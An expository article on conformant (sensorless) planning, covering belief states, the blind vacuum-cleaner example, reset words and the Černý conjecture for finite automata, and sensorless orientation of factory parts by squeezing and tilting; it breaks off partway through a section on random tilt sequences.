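# Guaranteed plans without sensing: when a fixed sequence of actions brings an AI agent to a safe goal from every possible starting state

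## What a guaranteed plan without sensing is

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding actions that take the world from its present state to a desired one. Classical planning assumes that the agent knows its starting state. In conformant planning, which textbooks also call sensorless planning, the agent doesn't know which of several possible states it starts in and observes nothing as it acts. The planner must therefore find one fixed sequence of actions that ends in the goal from all of those states.

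People often make such plans. *Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) points out that it can be hard to tell whether an instrument is sterile but easy to sterilise it, so it makes sense to sterilise it without checking. The instrument is then known to be sterile, whatever its earlier state. The paper also describes a patient who has one of several diseases when nobody can determine which. A drug therapy that covers every candidate disease, without harmful interactions between the drugs, is also a conformant plan, because it works even if the doctor never learns the diagnosis.

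The idea has roots in the robot motion planning of the 1980s. In *Expressive Planning and Explicit Knowledge*, Goldman and Boddy (1996) applied the word "conformant" to plans. Their example is a robot that moves towards an obstacle far enough to reach it from every possible starting position, and so ends at a known place. Smith and Weld built their planner two years later, and Bonet and Geffner (2000), in *Planning with Incomplete Information as Heuristic Search in Belief Space*, credit Smith and Weld with coining the term.

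### States, actions and goals

A state describes the world at one moment by specifying whether each fact in the model is true or false. An action changes some of those facts. The goal is a set of states, and reaching any one of them is enough. A goal is safe if the agent can stop in any of its states without harm.

Many actions have a precondition, something that must be true before the agent may take them. *Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a suitcase with two latches, each with its own key. To open a latch, the agent must hold the right key. If it does not, the model defines no result for the action.

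A conditional effect does not prevent the agent from acting when its condition is false. Palacios and Geffner (2014), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, write it as $C \to L$, meaning that $L$ becomes true if $C$ holds when the agent acts, and otherwise this effect does not occur. For example, a vacuum cleaner that sucks on a dirty square makes it clean, but the same action is also legal on a clean square, where it changes nothing.

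An agent without sensors can safely take an action without knowing whether its conditional effect will occur, but it must know that the action's preconditions hold. Goldman and Boddy state the classical rule that a plan's effects are undefined once any of its steps has an unsatisfied precondition.

### The exact definition

The central object is the belief state, the set of all states the world may be in, given the starting possibilities and the actions so far. Write $F(a,s)$ for the set of states that action $a$ may produce from state $s$. It has one member if the outcome is certain and several if it is not. When the agent takes action $a$ in belief state $b$, the new belief state is the union of the successors of the members of $b$:

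$$b_a = \bigcup_{s \in b} F(a,s)$$

Computing it means listing every outcome the action could have in each state in $b$, then combining the lists.

Now let $b_0$ contain every possible starting state and let $G$ be the goal. Take a sequence $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and let $b_i$ be the belief state after the first $i$ actions. The definition in Cimatti and Roveri (2011), in *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, then comes to this. The sequence is a conformant plan if

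- the precondition of each action $a_i$ holds in every state in $b_{i-1}$, and
- every state in $b_n$ belongs to $G$.

The definition covers every combination of starting state and outcomes of uncertain actions. When every action has exactly one outcome, Palacios and Geffner define a conformant plan more simply as a single sequence of actions that is an ordinary plan for each possible starting state taken separately.

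Cimatti and Roveri call a plan "reckless" if it includes an action that might not be allowed when the agent reaches it, and they reject all such plans. Their example is starting to repair an electrical device without being sure that the power is off. Some teaching material is looser. In *Search with Uncertainty*, a set of course slides, Hahsler gives the agent every action that is allowed in at least one state in the belief state. The lecture notes *Search with Nondeterminate Actions* accept this only if an illegal action has no effect. Otherwise the agent must keep to actions that are allowed in all the states, which is the right rule where a mistake can do damage.

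Apart from the preconditions, the definition puts no limit on the states the agent passes through before the end. A conformant plan can therefore pass through a dangerous state on its way to a safe goal, unless whoever wrote the model made the danger violate a precondition. In the drug therapy example, a plan that cures the disease is no use if two of the drugs poison the patient in the meantime.

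### A vacuum cleaner that cannot see

The standard textbook example has two squares side by side. Each is dirty or clean, and a vacuum cleaner stands on one of them, so there are eight possible states. The actions are Left, Right and Suck. Moving against a wall does nothing, so no action has a precondition. The goal is for both squares to be clean. The cleaner has a map of the squares but cannot detect dirt or its own position.

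The plan is Right, Suck, Left, Suck.

| After | What may still be the case | States |
|---|---|---|
| the start | cleaner on either square, any pattern of dirt | 8 |
| Right | cleaner on the right, any pattern of dirt | 4 |
| Suck | cleaner on the right, right square clean, left square unknown | 2 |
| Left | cleaner on the left, right square clean, left square unknown | 2 |
| Suck | cleaner on the left, both squares clean | 1 |

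An action whose outcome is certain can never enlarge a belief state, because each state in it has only one successor. The action shrinks the belief state when two states have the same successor. For example, if two states have the same dirt and differ only in whether the cleaner is on the left or the right, the action Right leads to the same state from both. The later move to the left merges no states, so the belief state still contains two.

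By the end, the agent knows the exact state of the world without having sensed anything. However, it cannot tell from that state whether the room was dirty to begin with, because all eight starting states lead to the same final state.

A guaranteed plan doesn't have to end in a single state. The goal here includes two states, since the cleaner may finish on either square. A sequence that brings a finite machine to the same state from every starting state is called a reset word. Eight states have 256 possible subsets, but Hahsler notes that the blind cleaner can reach only 12 of them, few enough to search for a plan by hand.

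### Plans with and without observations

Right, Suck, Left, Suck is an open-loop plan, in which the agent carries out a sequence fixed in advance, regardless of what it observes. Under closed-loop control, the agent's observations affect its next action.

An ordinary plan is also open-loop, but it is guaranteed to work from only one starting state. If the cleaner is known to start on the left and both squares are dirty, Suck, Right, Suck cleans both. If the cleaner started on the right, the same three actions would leave the left square dirty.

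A contingent plan branches on what the agent senses. Suppose the cleaner can sense its position and the dirt beneath it, and finds itself on a dirty left square. It can suck, move right, and suck again only if it finds dirt there. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) defines such problems by adding sensing actions, which reveal certain facts and leave the world unchanged. Some planners work out the whole tree of branches beforehand. Others plan with assumed values for the unknown facts and replan when an observation contradicts them.

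*FONDANT* (2026), which deals with agents that see every state but cannot predict the effects of their actions, defines a policy as a rule that picks the next action from the history so far or, in the simplest case, from the current state alone. The order of steps is therefore not fixed in advance. For example, a cleaner that sees both squares could suck if the square beneath it is dirty, move across if only the other square is dirty, and stop when both are clean. If the agent sees only part of the world, the rule can use belief states instead. After each observation, the agent rules out the states that could not have produced that observation, then looks up the action for the remaining set.

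A closed-loop planner has to prepare for every possible observation because it can't predict which ones the agent will receive. Without observations, the planner can compute the entire series of belief states, and so complete the proof that the plan works, before the agent moves. This holds even when actions have uncertain outcomes, because each belief state includes every possible outcome.

### Why such plans are strong, and why they are rare

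A contingent plan can fail if a sensor is faulty. If the sensor reports that a dirty square is clean, the cleaner in the branching plan stops and leaves the dirt. The blind cleaner cannot be misled this way because its actions do not depend on readings. In this sense, less sensing supports a stronger guarantee, since the plan reaches the goal whatever sensors would have shown. But the blind cleaner also cannot notice problems, so it will go through all four steps even if something breaks during the first.

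Few problems allow a guaranteed plan without sensing. *Search with Nondeterminate Actions* lists the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide about a three-by-three frame with one gap, as unsolvable without sensing. If two boards have the gap in the same place but the tiles in a different order, any fixed sequence of actions slides the tiles in the same positions on both. The boards therefore still differ at the end, and at most one of them is solved. A conformant plan needs actions that erase differences, such as sucking, which leaves a square clean whether or not it was dirty, or a goal that accepts the differences that remain.

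Palacios and Geffner concede that "few practical problems are purely conformant". They think the methods are useful mainly in contingent planning, where conformant situations arise as a special case. As a rule of thumb, Smith and Weld suggest branching on observations when sensing uses few resources and acting uses many or is dangerous, and considering a conformant plan when sensing is difficult or impossible.

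### What the guarantee depends on

A conformant plan is proved correct relative to a model, and the proof carries over to the world on three conditions.

**The list of starting states must be complete.** A plan that works for every state on the list also works for any subset of them, so extra states don't invalidate a plan, though they can make one impossible to find. A missing state is worse, because the plan is not guaranteed to work if the world starts in that state. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026), a simulated household robot had to find a bowl that was inside a closed cabinet. A vision-language model (GPT-4.1, which takes images as well as text) planned directly from the picture as if the bowl were within reach, and failed. The researchers' own system used the same model to estimate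 how likely each fact was, listed the most likely states, and passed them to a conformant planner. The list included states with the bowl inside the cabinet and states with it within reach, so the robot opened the cabinet first, which works in either case.

Their list stops once the total probability of its states reaches a chosen threshold, so it can leave out the true state. Azran and colleagues prove that the list includes the true state as long as the model's errors, summed over all the facts, stay below that threshold. In the tests, the system's first plan was valid in 66.7% of simple tasks, 50.0% of medium ones and 22.2% of hard ones. The robot completed 86.7%, 57.1% and 66.7% of these tasks because it kept looking and planned again when needed. These higher figures reflect closed-loop control built around conformant plans, so they are not evidence for fixed plans on their own.

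**The model of effects must be right.** A small change in what an action does can make a guaranteed plan fail. In the "erratic" version of the vacuum world, Suck on a dirty square sometimes cleans the neighbouring square as well, and on a clean square it sometimes drops dirt. *Beyond Classical Search*, a set of exercises for Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, asks students to show that the blind cleaner now has no solution. After Right there are four possible states, and Suck leads from those four back to the same four. No sequence of actions gets the number below four. Someone using the old model would still conclude that Right, Suck, Left, Suck works.

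**The agent must carry out the actions as written.** The order matters. Suck, Right, Suck, Left uses the same four actions but leaves dirt behind if the cleaner starts on the right with both squares dirty. In the household simulation, a movement may also fail because of a collision or the limits of the arm, but in the planner's model every action has one certain effect. A planner can add such failures to the model as possible outcomes, but the plan may then no longer be guaranteed to work. If a move to the other square sometimes leaves the cleaner where it was, every move in a fixed sequence might fail, so no sequence, however long, is guaranteed to clean both squares. A cleaner that can see would keep trying until it got across.

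All three conditions concern the guarantee that the agent reaches the goal. A fixed sequence can also guarantee that the agent does nothing outside the plan, which requires only faithful execution. A cleaner that does exactly Left, Left, Left meets the second guarantee but cleans nothing. The two guarantees are easy to confuse in deployed systems, where a designer may fix an agent's actions in advance without proving where they lead.

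The nine cases below start with a finite machine whose complete transition table is known, so the conditions hold by definition. Factory parts come next, and their table has to be worked out from geometry and mechanics. Two planning puzzles, about a hidden bomb and an object at an unknown location, show how programs find conformant plans, and a choice between two doors shows what happens when no safe plan exists. The later cases are about software and language models acting on incomplete information. They end with language-model agents and automated vehicles, for which engineers fix plans in advance to limit what the system can do.

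## Resetting a machine whose state is unknown

A finite automaton is a machine with finite lists of states and inputs, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of the two. The inputs are the agent's actions. Each action has exactly one outcome in a given state and, in the basic version, every state accepts every action, so the agent is uncertain only about the starting state. Mathematicians know exactly when a fixed sequence of actions can remove that uncertainty. How long the sequence must be is a harder question, and part of it has been open for about sixty years.

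Write $q \cdot w$ for the state that the machine reaches from state $q$ after the input sequence $w$, which automata theorists call a word. If $w$ is a reset word, $q \cdot w$ is the same state $s$ whatever $q$ was, and from $s$ the agent can continue with an ordinary plan. So if a machine has a reset word and the agent starts out knowing nothing, a goal has a conformant plan exactly when some path leads from $s$ to it. (A plan that works from every state has to work from $s$ too.)

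In *Synchronization of finite automata* (2022), Volkov traces the idea to experiments on machines with hidden states. In Moore's version, the experimenter chose each input based on the outputs so far. Ginsburg fixed the inputs in advance and used the outputs only to work out the machine's final state. Černý's 1964 version used no outputs. An earlier puzzle by Ashby also contains a reset word. Two noises haunt a house, and each goes on or off depending on whether someone plays the organ or burns incense. Ashby gave a three-step remedy for when both noises are on, and Volkov points out that the same steps silence the house from any of its four states.

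Reset words also occur in data transmission, where nobody has to apply them on purpose. A decoder for compressed text splits a stream of bits into codewords of different lengths, and its state is the part of a codeword it has read so far. Volkov gives a code with the codewords 000, 0010, 0011, 010, 0110, 0111, 10, 110 and 111. If the sender transmits 000, 0010, 0111 and noise flips the first bit, the decoder reads 10, 000, 10, 0111. It splits the stream in the wrong places at first, but it gets the last codeword right because it had just read the bits 010, which bring it to the end of a codeword from every state.

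### Nine inputs for four states

The standard example is Černý's four-state automaton. Its states 0, 1, 2 and 3 lie on a circle. Input $b$ moves the machine one step around the circle, with 3 leading back to 0. Input $a$ moves it from 0 to 1 and has no effect in the other three states. The word $abbbabbba$ resets the machine to state 1.

| After the block | Belief state | Size |
|---|---|---|
| the start | {0, 1, 2, 3} | 4 |
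| $a$ | {1, 2, 3} | 3 |
| $bbb$ | {0, 1, 2} | 3 |
| $a$ | {1, 2} | 2 |
| $bbb$ | {0, 1} | 2 |
| $a$ | {1} | 1 |

Only $a$ shrinks the belief state, and only when both 0 and 1 are in it. Applying $b$ three times moves each remaining state one step backwards, which puts two of them on 0 and 1 again.

No shorter word works. Input $b$ maps the full set to itself, so the set doesn't shrink until the first $a$, which leaves {1, 2, 3}. The next merger can come after two $b$'s, which give {0, 1, 3}, or after three, which give {0, 1, 2}. After two, the next $a$ leaves {1, 3}, which takes six more inputs to merge, for a total of ten. After three, it leaves {1, 2}, which takes four more, for a total of nine.

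### When a reset word exists

A word merges two states if it leads from both to the same state. Liu, in a 1962 thesis, and Černý independently proved that a machine has a reset word if and only if, for every pair of its states, some word merges them. The word may differ from pair to pair.

A reset word merges every pair of states, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose that every pair can be merged, and let the machine have $n$ states.

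1. Start with the full set, pick any two states, and apply a word that merges them. Each of the other states still leads to only one state, so the new belief state has at most $n-1$ members.
2. If more than one is left, pick any two of those. They are again a pair of states of the machine, so some word merges them as well. Apply it, and the set shrinks again.
3. Repeat until one state is left, which takes at most $n-1$ rounds. The words joined end to end form a reset word.

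The actions that merge one pair of possible states may also move the others. The proof holds wherever the others end up, because every pair of states in the machine can be merged, so no action prevents the agent from completing the reset.

The theorem gives a fast test. Make a graph with a node for every pair of states and every single state, $n(n+1)/2$ nodes in all, and an arrow for what each input does to each node. Then work backwards from the single states: mark the pairs that merge in one input, next the unmarked pairs that one input takes to a marked pair, and so on. A reset word exists if the search marks every pair. On Černý's automaton it finds all six:

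| Pair | Shortest merging word |
|---|---|
| {0, 1} | $a$ |
| {0, 3} | $ba$ |
| {2, 3} | $bba$ |
| {1, 2} | $bbba$ |
| {0, 2} | $abbba$ |
| {1, 3} | $babbba$ |

The search looks at each arrow once, so its running time is $O(|\Sigma| \, n^2)$, where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of inputs. A direct search through belief states may have to visit all $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets. For a machine with 100 states, the first search has 5,050 nodes and the second has up to roughly $10^{30}$. According to *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026), nobody knows a test with a better worst case, or whether one exists, but for random machines with two inputs, one method has an average running time proportional to $n$.

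All this assumes that someone can write out the table of states. Twenty true-or-false facts make more than a million states, so planning is much harder when the world is described by facts and actions, as in the bomb problem below.

The proof also shows how to build a plan. A greedy program repeatedly finds the pair of states in the current belief state with the shortest merging word and applies that word. On Černý's automaton it runs into the problem described above and returns $abbababbba$, which is one input longer than necessary.

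### Why reversible actions leave the uncertainty in place

Suppose a lamp has a single button that toggles it between on and off. As in the 8-puzzle, someone who can't see the lamp can't guarantee that it ends up off, because the two possible starting states still lead to different results after any number of presses. A separate "off" button would guarantee it in one press. A software request that is safe to repeat works similarly to the "off" button.

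The push-button lamp is a small permutation automaton, a machine in which every input takes different states to different states. No sequence of inputs can merge two states, so a belief state with $k$ members always keeps exactly $k$ members. Černý's automaton without its input $a$ is of this kind, and its belief state alternates between {0, 2} and {1, 3} if it starts at {0, 2}. Such actions are reversible because the current state and the last input determine the previous state. A plan that removes uncertainty therefore needs at least one irreversible action. In a factory, this may be a physical push that turns a part the same way up from two different positions.

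A machine with an irreversible action may still have no reset word. If one entry in Černý's table is changed so that $a$ moves the machine from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, $a$ still merges two states, but no reset word exists. Input $a$ now never changes whether the state is even or odd, and $b$ always does, so no input sequence can bring an even starting state and an odd one to the same state. The pair test detects this, because the search marks only {0, 2} and {1, 3}.

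*Synchronizing groups and weakly perfect graphs* (2026) surveys research on which families of reversible actions yield a reset word when combined with one merging action. For a family to work with every merging action, there must be no division of the states into blocks that all its actions keep together. The moves round the four-state circle do not meet this condition, because they keep the odd states together and the even states together.

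### How long a reset word has to be

Černý's automaton can be built with any number of states $n$. Input $b$ moves the machine one step round a circle of $n$ states, and input $a$ moves it from 0 to 1. The shortest reset word is $(ab^{n-1})^{n-2}a$, which has $n(n-2)+1 = (n-1)^2$ inputs. The Černý conjecture is that every $n$-state machine with a reset word has one of length at most $(n-1)^2$. Starke appears to have been the first to publish it, in 1966.

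Mathematicians have proved only much weaker bounds. The argument from pairs gives a crude one. A shortest merging word never visits the same pair twice, so each round takes at most $n(n-1)/2$ inputs, and there are at most $n-1$ rounds. In the early 1980s Pin and Frankl improved this by showing that a belief state with $k$ members needs at most $\binom{n-k+2}{2}$ inputs to shrink, which adds up to at most $(n^3-n)/6$ inputs over all rounds. For four states the rounds take at most 1, 3 and 6 inputs, and the greedy program's word for Černý's automaton reaches all three limits, with $a$, $bba$ and $babbba$.

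Since then the bound has barely improved. Volkov (2025), in *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds*, reports that the best bound is Shitov's, about $0.1654n^3$ for large $n$, compared with Pin and Frankl's $0.1667n^3$. Nobody has proved a bound that grows only with the square of $n$. If the conjecture is true, the shortest reset word for a machine with 1,000 states has at most 998,001 inputs, while Pin and Frankl's formula gives a limit of 166,666,500.

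The conjecture was still open late in 2026. Szykuła listed it as an open problem in August, and two November papers, *G+ Method and Černý Conjecture* (Păun, 2026) and *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* (2026), also treat it as unproved. In July, Zhu (2026) proved a large special case in *The Černý Conjecture for One-Cluster Automata via Annular Spectral Descent*. Zhu produced the proof with OpenAI's Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and then verified it. The proof covers machines with an input that, repeated often enough, leads from every state into the same cycle. If the cycle has $m$ states and the machine needs at most $\ell$ repetitions to reach it, some reset word has at most $(m-1)(n-1) + m\ell$ inputs, which never exceeds $(n-1)^2$.

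Typical machines are far easier to reset than Černý's. Chapuy and Perarnau proved, as Szykuła reports, that a machine with $n$ states, two inputs and a randomly filled table has a reset word of length $O(\sqrt{n}\log n)$ with probability approaching 1 as $n$ grows. Experiments on machines with up to 10,000 states suggest that the true length is closer to $\sqrt{n}$.

Even when a machine is known to have a reset word, its shortest one can be hard to find. Rystsov proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a machine has a reset word of at most a given length, so a fast method for this would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known ones. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a machine. The puzzle is to make each variable in a list true or false so that every clause in a second list is satisfied. A clause is satisfied if at least one of its conditions holds (for example,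 "the first variable is true or the third is false"). Each clause gets a row of states, one for each variable in order and one more at the end, and all the rows lead to the same final state. Input $a$ makes the current variable true, and $b$ makes it false. If that choice satisfies the row's clause, the machine jumps to the final state. Otherwise it moves to the next state in the row. With $n$ variables, any $n+1$ inputs reset this machine, but $n$ inputs do so only if they represent a solution to the puzzle.

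Gawrychowski and Straszak showed that the shortest length is also hard to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of it, for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$. This matters less if the aim is only to guarantee reaching the goal, because a reset word that is longer than necessary still resets the machine.

### Some starting states and a safe set

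A planner usually knows something about the starting state and doesn't need to reach one exact final state. Let $S$ be the set of possible starting states and $G$ the set of safe ones. The agent needs a word that takes every state in $S$ to some state in $G$, not necessarily the same one. On Černý's automaton with $S = \{0, 2\}$ and $G = \{1, 2\}$, the single input $a$ is enough, and two possible states remain. Reversible actions can also be enough. For example, $bb$ takes $S = \{0, 1\}$ to $G = \{2, 3\}$.

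This requirement is looser than a full reset, but it is much harder to tell whether a plan exists. Suppose the machine may start in state 1, 2 or 3, and has a safe state and a trap, neither of which it can leave. Each of its three inputs leads from two of the starting states to the safe state and from the other to the trap. The first input traps 3, the second traps 2, and the third traps 1. Any pair of starting states therefore has a plan one input long, but no plan works for all three, because whichever input comes first traps one of them. Checking pairs was enough for a full reset because it didn't matter where the states outside the pair went. Here those states can end up in the trap, so the planner has to keep track of the whole set.

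Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, meaning memory that grows only as a power of the input size, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody has a fast method for any of them. The hardness here follows from an older result, which Volkov uses for a related problem. Given several automata over the same two or more inputs, each with a starting state and some accepting states, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether one word takes all of them to accepting states. These automata can be treated as one large machine, where $S$ contains all the starting states and $G$ all the accepting states. No input leads from one automaton to another, so a word takes $S$ into $G$ exactly when every automaton accepts it. A fast method for deciding whether a plan from $S$ to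 $G$ exists would therefore solve the older problem too. Polynomial memory is enough to decide this, since a search that tries out inputs only has to store the current belief state and a count of the steps. Szykuła notes that deciding whether a given subset can be merged into a single state is also PSPACE-complete.

These results concern the worst case, and a quick check settles many others. If the machine has a reset word and a path leads from the resulting state to $G$, the agent can reset the machine and then follow the path, whatever $S$ is. The hard cases are those where this fails, typically because the machine has traps or its actions don't merge enough states.

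### Actions that some states forbid

So far every state has accepted every input, but when inputs have preconditions, some entries in the table are missing. A carefully synchronizing word is a reset word that uses an input only when every state in the current belief state accepts it. The pair test fails again, because a word that merges two states may be illegal from a third. Martyugin proved that deciding whether a carefully synchronizing word exists is PSPACE-complete.

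The shortest carefully synchronizing word can also be exponentially long. One example is a machine that forces the agent to count in binary. It has $2k$ states in $k$ columns, each with a lower and an upper state, plus a final state where every input is allowed and leaves the machine in that state. The inputs are as follows.

- **Clear** leads from both states of every column to the lower one. All states accept it.
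- **Add-$i$**, one for each column $i$, leads from the lower state of column $i$ to the upper one, and from the upper states of all earlier columns to the lower ones. Later columns stay as they are. The upper state of column $i$ and the lower states of earlier columns forbid it.
- **Finish** leads from every upper state to the final state. Lower states forbid it.

At the start any state is possible, and every input except Clear is illegal in at least one of them, so Clear has to come first. After that, the belief state has one state in each column (plus the final state) and can be read as a binary number, where a lower state is 0 and an upper state is 1. The only legal Add input is always the one that raises this number by one. Clear would only undo the progress, and Finish is illegal until all the columns are in their upper states. With two columns, the shortest word is Clear, Add-1, Add-2,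 Add-1, Finish. With $k$ columns, the shortest word has $2^k + 1$ inputs.

With twenty columns, the machine has 41 states and its shortest reset word has 1,048,577 inputs. If every state accepted every input and the machine had a reset word, Pin and Frankl's bound would guarantee one of at most 11,480 inputs. Forbidding actions in some states can therefore make even the shortest guaranteed plan far too long to carry out.

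A planner can treat forbidden actions as ordinary ones by adding a trap state outside $G$, which no action leaves, and sending every illegal move there. Any word that takes $S$ into $G$ on the enlarged machine uses no illegal action, because $G$ cannot be reached from the trap. If the planner also redirects every move into a dangerous state to the trap, any plan that reaches $G$ on the enlarged machine never enters a dangerous state.

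## Turning a part to a known orientation without sensors

A planner must derive the transition table for a metal part on a factory bench from the part's shape and the mechanics of contact, because no ready-made table exists. Robotics researchers have done this since the 1980s and have run the resulting plans on real machines, where a plan that is correct in theory may still fail.

Moulding and stamping machines turn out parts facing every way, but the next machine on an assembly line needs them all the same way round. Factories usually use a vibratory bowl feeder, in which parts climb a spiral track while pins and cutouts knock the wrongly oriented ones back into the bowl. Goldberg (1993), in *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors*, calls the design of these tracks a "black art". Specialists work by trial and error, there may be no track that works for a given part, and redesigning a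 feeder for a new part can take months. A robot that orients parts by a fixed sequence of motions would need only a new program for each new part.

### How walls and corners remove uncertainty

Suppose a robot is at an unknown position in an empty square room. If it drives north for long enough, a wall stops it. If it then drives west for long enough, it ends in the northwest corner, wherever it began. This is Goldberg's example of compliant motion, in which the robot pushes in one direction and the surfaces it meets determine the rest of its path. Mason (1985), in *The Mechanics of Manipulation*, pointed out that many robot operations remove uncertainty about an object's location this way without sensors, but that using them well requires a planner that can analyse the mechanics.

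The same idea works when the object moves and the walls are part of a tray. *Gaining Information Without Sensors* (LaValle, 2020) describes a ball in a tray with barriers glued to the floor. After each tilt the ball rolls until it stops, and all the positions that lead to the same resting place merge into one. Six tilts bring the ball to a chosen spot from anywhere in the tray.

Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, dropped flat parts at random into a tray held by an industrial robot arm. When the arm tilted the tray, the part slid into and along the walls and into corners. A part that meets a wall at an angle tends to turn until it lies flat against it, which turns many starting orientations into one. Erdmann and Mason's planner used a simple model of sliding to search for a sequence of tilts that leaves only one possible orientation. Such a sequence exists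 for some parts. The one for an Allen key (an L-shaped hexagonal wrench) has five tilts, which Mannam (2019), in *Model-free Sensorless Manipulation*, lists as south, southwest, southeast, northeast, southeast.

Erdmann and Mason observe that these plans make "mechanical decisions in place of environmental inquiries". The same tilt can turn a part clockwise from one orientation and anticlockwise from another, so a fixed program can move the part differently depending on its starting state. A planner's model can represent this with a conditional effect, which makes an action's result depend on the state in which it is applied.

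In their physical tests, they report, "sometimes the programs work". A year later, Mason, Christiansen and Mitchell (1989), in *Experiments in robot learning*, instead had robots learn the effects of tilts from experience. One robot stored the result of each tilt and another generalised across tilt angles. Both then searched for a plan, and made a single random tilt if they found none. Mason and his colleagues report that the "chief complication" occurs when the object hits a wall, so the contact that removes uncertainty is also the hardest part of the motion to predict.

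### Squeezing a polygon between two jaws

Goldberg chose an action with simpler mechanics, which he calls a squeeze action. A gripper with two parallel jaws turns to a set angle, closes as far as it can, and opens again. The part is flat, and its convex hull, which is its outline with any notches filled in, is a polygon. The jaws touch only the hull because they are straight and cannot reach into a notch.

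The diameter function $d(\theta)$ gives the distance between the jaws when both just touch a part at angle $\theta$ to them. As the jaws close, the part turns in whichever direction lets them come closer together. It stops at a local minimum of $d$, where one of its edges lies flat against a jaw. Every starting angle between two neighbouring peaks of $d$ leads to the minimum between them. The squeeze function $s(\theta)$, which gives the part's angle after a squeeze for each angle before it, is therefore a staircase that is constant between peaks and jumps at each peak.

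Goldberg works through a rectangle one and a half times as long as it is wide, say 3 cm by 2 cm. Let $\theta$ be the angle between its long sides and the jaws. Then

$$d(\theta) = 3|\sin\theta| + 2|\cos\theta|.$$

The diameter has minima of 2 cm at 0°, where the long sides lie against the jaws, and 3 cm at 90°, where the short sides do. It peaks at about 3.6 cm, the length of the diagonal, at 56.3° and 123.7°. A part that starts between −56.3° and 56.3° therefore ends at 0°, and one that starts between 56.3° and 123.7° ends at 90°. The pattern repeats every 180°.

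The algorithm builds the plan backwards, starting with the last squeeze.

1. Find the widest step of the staircase. Here it is the interval from −56.3° to 56.3°, which is 112.6° wide. One squeeze takes all of it to a single angle.
2. Find the widest interval, with both ends at jumps, whose results after one squeeze span less than the interval just found. The interval from −56.3° to 123.7° qualifies. Its results are 0° and 90°, which span 90°, and 90° is less than 112.6°.
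3. Repeat the second step with the new interval until it covers a full period of the staircase. The interval here is already 180° wide, so the search ends.

The gripper first squeezes at 0°, which leaves the rectangle at 0° or 90°, and then turns by 45°. The rectangle is now at −45° or 45° relative to the jaws, and both angles lie inside the widest step. The second squeeze therefore lines the long sides up with the jaws in either case.

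| Starting angle | After the squeeze at 0° | Angle to the turned jaws | After the squeeze at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0° | −45° | 45° |
| 70° | 90° | 45° | 45° |
| 100° | 90° | 45° | 45° |
| 150° | 180° | 135° | 225° |

The last row ends half a turn away from the others, but a rectangle looks the same after half a turn. The 45° gripper turn also has a margin of 11.3° on either side, because any turn between 33.7° and 56.3° would keep both possibilities inside the widest step.

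### Why every polygon has a plan

The search could only fail by getting stuck, with no wider interval available before it had covered a full period. Goldberg proves that this never happens. Let $T$ be the smallest period of the staircase, so that $s(\theta+T) = s(\theta)+T$, and suppose the current interval has a length $h$ smaller than $T$. If the part may be at any angle from $\theta$ to $\theta+h$, the results of one squeeze span $s(\theta+h)-s(\theta)$. The staircase climbs by exactly $T$ in each period, and it follows that

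$$\int_0^T \big[s(\theta+h)-s(\theta)\big]\,d\theta = hT.$$

The average span is therefore exactly $h$. The spans can't all equal $h$, because $h$ would then be a period, and $T$ is the smallest period. So for some $\theta$ the results span less than $h$. The planner can extend that interval to the right as far as the next jump without changing its results, which makes it longer than $h$. The search therefore always finds a wider interval until it reaches $T$.

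A part with $n$ edges has a staircase with $O(n)$ jumps, and therefore $O(n^2)$ intervals with both ends at jumps. The algorithm sorts these intervals by the span of their results and goes through the list once, which takes $O(n^2 \log n)$ time. Goldberg also shows that no squeeze plan is shorter than the one the algorithm finds. Chen and Ierardi proved that the number of squeezes is at most proportional to $n$, which reduces the running time to $O(n^2)$. Goldberg's program planned for hundreds of shapes in well under a second each on an early-1990s workstation.

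General methods for finite automata are slower here. After one squeeze, only finitely many orientations remain, and the gripper's angles fall into $O(n^2)$ classes, with every angle in a class having the same effect. A planner could therefore treat the part as an automaton and test whether its states can be merged. Eppstein found a fast algorithm for automata whose inputs preserve the order of states around a circle, as squeezes do, but it would take $O(n^4)$ time on this problem. It would also have to test each polygon separately, whereas Goldberg's proof covers all polygons.

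Such a guarantee is unusual in robotics. Goldberg cites Canny and Reif's result that, for compliant motion in general, deciding whether a guaranteed plan exists is at least as hard as any problem in nondeterministic exponential time, a class that includes problems no computer could solve in practice.

### What symmetry leaves undecided

The theorem guarantees an orientation only up to symmetry. A gripper with two identical jaws is the same after half a turn, so if a squeeze plan takes a part from 20° to 45°, it takes the same part from 200° to 225°. A part with no symmetry of its own can therefore end in two orientations. An equilateral triangle can end in six, 60° apart, because its own symmetry combines with the gripper's. Features inside the outline don't reduce the possibilities. A square plate with a hole near one corner has the same convex hull as a plain square, so a squeeze plan leaves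 four possible places for the hole.

Goldberg removes the half-turn ambiguity with the push-grasp, in which one jaw pushes the part for some distance before the other closes. A pushed part turns according to where its centre of mass lies relative to the jaw, which differs between the two orientations unless the part is symmetrical. The same algorithm and proof apply, with a different staircase. For a house-shaped part with five edges, the plan has three push-grasps, at 0°, 72° and 135°. But the planner has to know the part's centre of mass, and the push has to be long enough for an edge to settle against the jaw.

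### Tilting at random

Like Erdmann and Mason, Mannam, Alexander Volkov and colleagues (2019) used no sensors to guide the tilts, but they also did no planning. In *Sensorless Pose Determination Using Randomized Action Sequences*, they randomly chose a sequence of 50 tilts, each in one of eight compass directions. A robot arm repeated this sequence 500 times with an Allen key in a square aluminium tray, shaking the tray hard before each trial to randomise the key's starting position. An overhead camera recorded the key but did not influence the tilts.

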